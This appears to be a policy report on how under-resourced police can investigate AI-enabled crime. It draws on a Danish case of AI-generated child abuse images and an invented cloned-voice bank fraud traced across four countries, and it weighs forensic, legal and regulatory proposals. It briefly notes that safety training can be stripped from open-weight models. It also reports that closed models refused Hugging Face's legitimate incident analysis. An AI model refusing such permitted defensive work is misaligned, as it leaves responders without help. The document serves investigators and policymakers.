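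The man had 36,209 illegal images, which he had made with AI programs on his own computer. He distributed them for eight months and earned at least 25,000 kroner (€3,329). His chat messages mention Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, but the judgments don't identify the model he used.

He admitted the facts but argued that the images were legal because they didn't show real children. Since 2003, Danish law has covered realistic images of children who don't exist, and both courts found him guilty. The district court sentenced him to 15 months in prison, 12 of them suspended. In June 2025, the appeal court raised the sentence to 18 months, with none suspended.

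The district court had been lenient mainly because there was no proof that anyone had trained the models on real abuse images. A police officer had tried to make pornographic images with a model trained without any pornography, and it couldn't produce them. But he didn't know whether a model trained on adult pornography and drawings of children could have produced the images in this case. A small unit could repeat his informal experiment if it had an officer with the time and skills.

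### Why matching known images failed

Police usually search for abuse images by comparing each file's fingerprint with a database of images from earlier cases. Some fingerprints still match after someone resizes the image. The British police database holds millions of files, and border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). This check misses anything that isn't in the database, including a photograph of real abuse that nobody has shared yet.

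In the Danish case, police had no record of any of the images from earlier cases. An officer had to look through them and remove the obvious fakes, such as people with three or four arms. Reviewing the remaining 36,209 at five seconds each would take about 50 hours. The officer believed that AI had made all of them, but he couldn't rule out that some were photographs of real people.

This uncertainty can hurt children, because police may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist or fail to look for one who does. Riehle (2025), in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes how hard it has become to identify real victims. Some generated images also show real children. The British factsheet mentions a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse.

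Matching is still useful after the first case. If the Danish police share their image fingerprints, a force in Malawi can use them to find copies of the same images on a customer's phone, but not new images that the customer makes on a laptop.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them taken down, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The Danish man alone had nearly six times as many as the IWF found in those six months, though his total includes duplicates. The IWF's count is therefore probably a small part of what exists.

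### New laws on images and models

Europol said a lack of national laws made the case "exceptionally challenging", according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. Denmark didn't have this problem, but its police needed help from other countries. If generated images are legal where a customer lives, the police there may have no grounds to search the customer's home.

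Governments have since extended their laws from child sexual abuse images to the models that generate them. Britain had already banned the images, and its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised to make them, with up to five years in prison. In August 2026, the Act's official text still marked this offence as not yet in force.

EU negotiators agreed on a similar offence in June 2026. IWF (2026) reports that every member state would have to ban the design, adaptation and supply of AI systems built specifically for this purpose, and the possession of generated images. The agreement still needed formal adoption, after which each country would have to write it into national law. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) adds that the directive gives prosecutors more time to bring cases.

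Another EU measure applies before anyone commits a crime. A change to the AI Act bars companies from putting a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against making such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The Parliament approved the change in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). For an open-weight model, a court may have to decide whether a safeguard that any user can remove is reasonable.

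A low-resource state could close the most important gap by copying Denmark's 2003 law. Danish courts apply the law to images that look like photographs, so a state that copied it wouldn't have to investigate every offensive cartoon.

### A bank fraud across four countries

Police investigating a cloned-voice fraud have no image database to search, and the fraud can involve more countries than their unit has investigators. The following case is invented.

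Late on a Friday, a clerk at a bank in a low-income state gets a call from someone who sounds like the finance director. The caller asks her to send $180,000 to a supplier's new account, and she does. The caller is a fraudster who used an AI model to copy the director's voice from a conference speech online. He lives in a second country and works through a computer rented from a hosting company in a third, and the model's developer is in a fourth. The real director notices the payment on Monday.

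Suppose that the fraudster used a closed model, which he reached from the rented computer.

1. The bank asks the bank that received the money to freeze it, and the police apply for a court order. If the money has gone abroad, they send an urgent request through INTERPOL. The fraudster has had a whole weekend to move it, and the court order may take weeks.

2. The bank saves its recording of the call, and the national response team helps it to copy the logs of its phone system. The police order the telecom operator to hand over the call records under national law. They also have to rule out the finance director, whose voice is on the recording. A small team gets stuck here if the bank never recorded the call or the operator takes a week to answer.

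3. The call records lead to an internet calling company and then to the rented computer. The police send a preservation request through the Budapest Convention's contact points if both countries are members, and otherwise through INTERPOL or straight to the company. Some companies will ignore an email from a police unit they have never heard of.

4. The police try to work out which AI service made the voice. The hosting company's connection records may show it, and so may a payment. The recording itself is less helpful, because phone calls compress sound and remove details that detection software relies on. If nobody can identify the service, the police can only write to the likeliest companies.

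5. The police ask the developer to preserve the account records and any stored recordings. The developer can volunteer the account details if its law allows, but the recordings will normally require mutual legal assistance. It can also ban the account and search for others that copied the same voice. The account may turn out to be stolen, and a unit that has never made such a request may not know what to ask for.

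6. The payment firm, the email provider and the fraudster's internet provider can help to put a name to the account. The prosecutor may need a separate formal request for each country. A small justice ministry could easily spend a year on this step.

7. Police in the fraudster's country search his home under their own law, either at the first country's request or in a case of their own. If that country doesn't extradite its citizens, its prosecutors can try him there. The bank's country then has to send its evidence abroad, and perhaps its witnesses too, which its police may not be able to afford.

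The developer's records could save this investigation months. They might contain a home internet address, payment card details and a list of the other voices the man has copied, which the police could use to warn his next victims.

### The same fraud with an open-weight model

Now suppose he downloaded an open-weight voice model and ran it on the rented computer. Freezing the money and tracing the call work as before, but the developer has no account to look up and can't ban him.

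| What the police need | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the script and the generated voice | Developer's servers, if it kept them | Rented computer or the fraudster's own devices |
| The fraudster's identity | Developer, hosting company, payment firm, telecom operator | Hosting company, payment firm, telecom operator |
| A link between the voice and the model | Developer compares the recording with its stored audio | Examiner finds the model and the audio on a device |
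| A way to stop the next call | Developer bans the account | Hosting company closes the machine, but he can copy the model to another |

The website that hosts the model may have a record of the offender's internet address, unless he got his copy from a friend. If 40,000 other people downloaded the same model that month, the record won't help the police find him, but it could help confirm his guilt once they have a suspect.

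The hosting company becomes the most important source of evidence, because its disk may hold the model, the conference speech and the fake call. The police have little time to preserve these files. Suppose the fraudster closes his hosting account on Friday evening, the bank reports the crime on Monday, and the company wipes the disk seven days after the account closed. If the telecom operator supplies the call records on Tuesday, the police have three days left to ask the company to preserve the disk. If the operator takes until Friday, the request will probably arrive too late.

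The most urgent international request therefore depends on a telecom operator in the bank's own country. A low-resource state can speed up the operator's part without a treaty, for example by agreeing with its operators on a 24-hour deadline for fraud cases.

A fraudster with a good laptop can fake a voice for a phone call without renting a computer to run the model. The call still has to pass through a phone company and the money has to reach an account, so the police may find him anyway. But the best evidence of how he made the voice would be on the laptop, which the police in his country would have to seize before he deleted the files.

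An examiner who gets the laptop can test the model directly, which is an advantage over an investigator who depends on a developer. If the fraudster left his settings and script behind, the examiner can run them again and compare the result with the bank's recording. Many models include some randomness, so the two voices may differ slightly even if the settings are right. A saved copy of the original audio would be much stronger evidence.

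De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that it is hard to trace malicious activity to a particular open-weight model, because people can run the model without keeping records and disable any watermark. This is right, but the police in this case need to find the fraudster more than the model, because a court could convict him of fraud without knowing which program copied the voice.

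### Which proposals would help

Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to deal with open-weight models. Most would help with only one or two steps of the bank's case.

| Proposal | Where it would help | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic guide for seized models | Examining the computer | No published guide is easy to find |
| Regional laboratories | Examining the computer | INTERPOL recommends them |
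| Common case library | Writing requests and preparing for trial | The Council of Europe has a general one |
| Customer checks by hosting companies | Identifying the fraudster | Some companies do them; the US government proposed a duty in 2024 |
| Duties before a model's release | Preventing the crime | EU and British rules on abuse images, not all in force |
| Early warning to response teams | Stopping the payment | Public test reports, but no obvious dedicated channel |

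#### A guide, a laboratory and a library

A forensic guide for seized models would probably give the best value of these six. An examiner who has only worked on phones may not recognise a model file, or may switch off a computer while the model is still in memory. A guide could give a fairly short list of what to save: the model, any extra file trained on one person's voice, the program's settings, the source recordings and the output. Some image programs also write the user's request into the picture file, where an examiner can read it.

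The guide should also explain how to identify a model. Websites that distribute models often publish a fingerprint for each file, so an examiner can check in minutes whether a seized file is an unaltered copy. If the fraudster has trained the model further, its fingerprint won't match the published one, just as a new abuse image has no match in the police database.

A few specialists could write such a guide in weeks. The Danish officers would be good candidates, because they have already explained this kind of evidence to two courts. The guide would need translation and regular updates, which donors tend to find less attractive than a new laboratory.

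Examiners also need legal protection if possessing the model is itself a crime. The British law lets the government authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, mentions AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as possible testers. A country that copied the British offence without an exception could put its own forensic staff at risk of prosecution.

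A regional laboratory would help a country that has seized a computer but has nobody to examine it. In the bank's case, the computer is in the fraudster's country, so the laboratory would help only if that country had access to it. INTERPOL also notes that Africa has no common framework for exchanging digital evidence. Even a good laboratory report might therefore be hard to use in a neighbouring country's court.

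The Council of Europe's page on Operation Cumberland is part of a collection of 25 cases, a good start on a shared library. It lists the treaty powers that police could have used, so a prosecutor can look for the right ones in a similar case. But it doesn't include the requests, how long replies took or how the examiners handled the devices. A request with the names removed, for use as a template, would save a prosecutor more work than another summary. The Danish judgments would also be useful in English and French.

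#### Checks on the people who rent computers

If hosting companies had to check their customers' identities, the police could get a name from the company at the third step. A fraudster could defeat a simple check with a stolen passport, or choose a company in a country without the rule. Checks would still make it harder to rent a new machine every week, and they would also help with ordinary hacking and phishing.

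Identity checks would also burden some honest customers. A student in Malawi without a credit card or an accepted identity document might lose access to rented computers, while an experienced fraudster could buy someone else's identity. A more modest rule would require companies to keep a rented machine's disk for 30 days after the machine is closed and to staff a contact address for police requests. This would have saved the evidence in the bank's case even if the customer had given a false name, though the company would have to pay for the storage and protect the data.

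#### Duties before release

Rules on developers and model websites are meant to prevent crimes, so they would do little for an investigation already under way. Safeguards that train a model to refuse are weak prevention. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found people can quickly and easily remove them from open-weight models.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better. The Danish officer's experiment suggests this, because his model couldn't make what wasn't in its training data. But a user can add the missing material later, and some abilities can't be left out. A voice model that couldn't copy voices would be useless to a film studio or to a patient who is losing the ability to speak.

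De Gregorio would restrict specific dangerous abilities rather than whole models, after careful tests. In one version, most of a model would be open, but only people who had proved their identity could access its most sensitive parts. De Gregorio acknowledges that this is technically challenging. The paper also describes a problem with the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models. On a strict reading, few open-weight models qualify because their developers don't publish the training data, but a loose reading could let dangerous models escape scrutiny.

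The British law avoids much of this difficulty by punishing people who adapt a model to make abuse images and leaving ordinary developers alone. Such a law is easier to defend, but the police have to find the adapted model before they can enforce it.

#### Early warning

Developers often announce a model before they release the weights. Moonshot AI gave about ten days' notice for Kimi K3, according to Uren. Testers could use such a gap to tell national response teams what the model is likely to change. For a voice model, the warning might be one sentence in the local language advising banks to phone the director back on a known number before making an unusual payment.

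That phone call would have stopped the hypothetical fraud, and it also works against human impersonators. If the team issued a warning about every new model, people would soon ignore them. A five-person team needs to issue only two or three warnings a year, each with a specific action for recipients to take.

De Gregorio suggests sharing intelligence on AI-driven attacks through bodies such as America's cybersecurity agency, ENISA and a NATO-accredited centre. Few low-income states have close ties to any of them. Sending warnings to the national incident response teams on Shadowserver's list would reach far more of the countries that need them.

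### Whether police need special skills for AI

Many investigators would say that fraud is the same crime whether or not a model wrote the script or made the voice. The bank's case largely supports them, because the police need the same freezing order, call records and foreign requests that they would need for a human impersonator. A country that can't get call records within a week would gain very little from a course on AI models.

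The argument is less convincing for the examination of devices, because general fraud training doesn't cover the questions that arise there. In Denmark, how the models had been trained affected the first sentence a court imposed. Police also have to decide whether an image shows a real child, and a bank may accuse its own finance director if nobody can explain how her voice came to be on a recording.

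They don't require a new unit either. In a team of five, one full-time AI specialist would be 20% of the staff and might have nothing to do for months. The money would be better spent on a day or two on AI models within an existing forensic course, a written guide, and a specialist abroad whom investigators can phone. Operation Cumberland supports this approach, since the officer who tested the model in Denmark had taken extra computer courses after joining the police.

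### Defenders' tools and rules made abroad

A broad limit on open-weight models would take tools away from the people who respond to crime. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse a break-in to its own systems because the closed models refused the task. Uren gives this as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models.

This is a good argument against a general ban but a weak one against the new rules on abuse images, because a response team does not need a model optimised to make such images. Hacking is the difficult case because the ability to read and explain attack commands helps investigators and intruders alike, and nobody has found a reliable way to release it only to investigators.

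According to Uren, an unnamed source told Axios that leading American AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. Such a ban would remove these companies' cheaper competitors, so governments should ask for evidence from someone who doesn't sell closed models.

Poor states have little influence over any of these rules. Malawi can't make a Chinese or American developer delay a release, and the developer would hardly notice a fine from Malawi's regulator. But Malawi may benefit from laws passed elsewhere. De Gregorio notes that the AI Act applies to any model available in the EU, including one that a foreign developer posts on Hugging Face. If a developer makes its model safer for Europe, it may release the same version everywhere.

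European rules reflect European priorities: the EU's ban on systems without reasonable safety measures covers sexual images, while a bank in Malawi may be more worried about cloned voices in Chichewa. African governments could ask for tests in their own languages, and would probably have more success asking through a regional body than alone. They can set deadlines for their telecom operators and require banks to call back before a large payment without a developer's permission.
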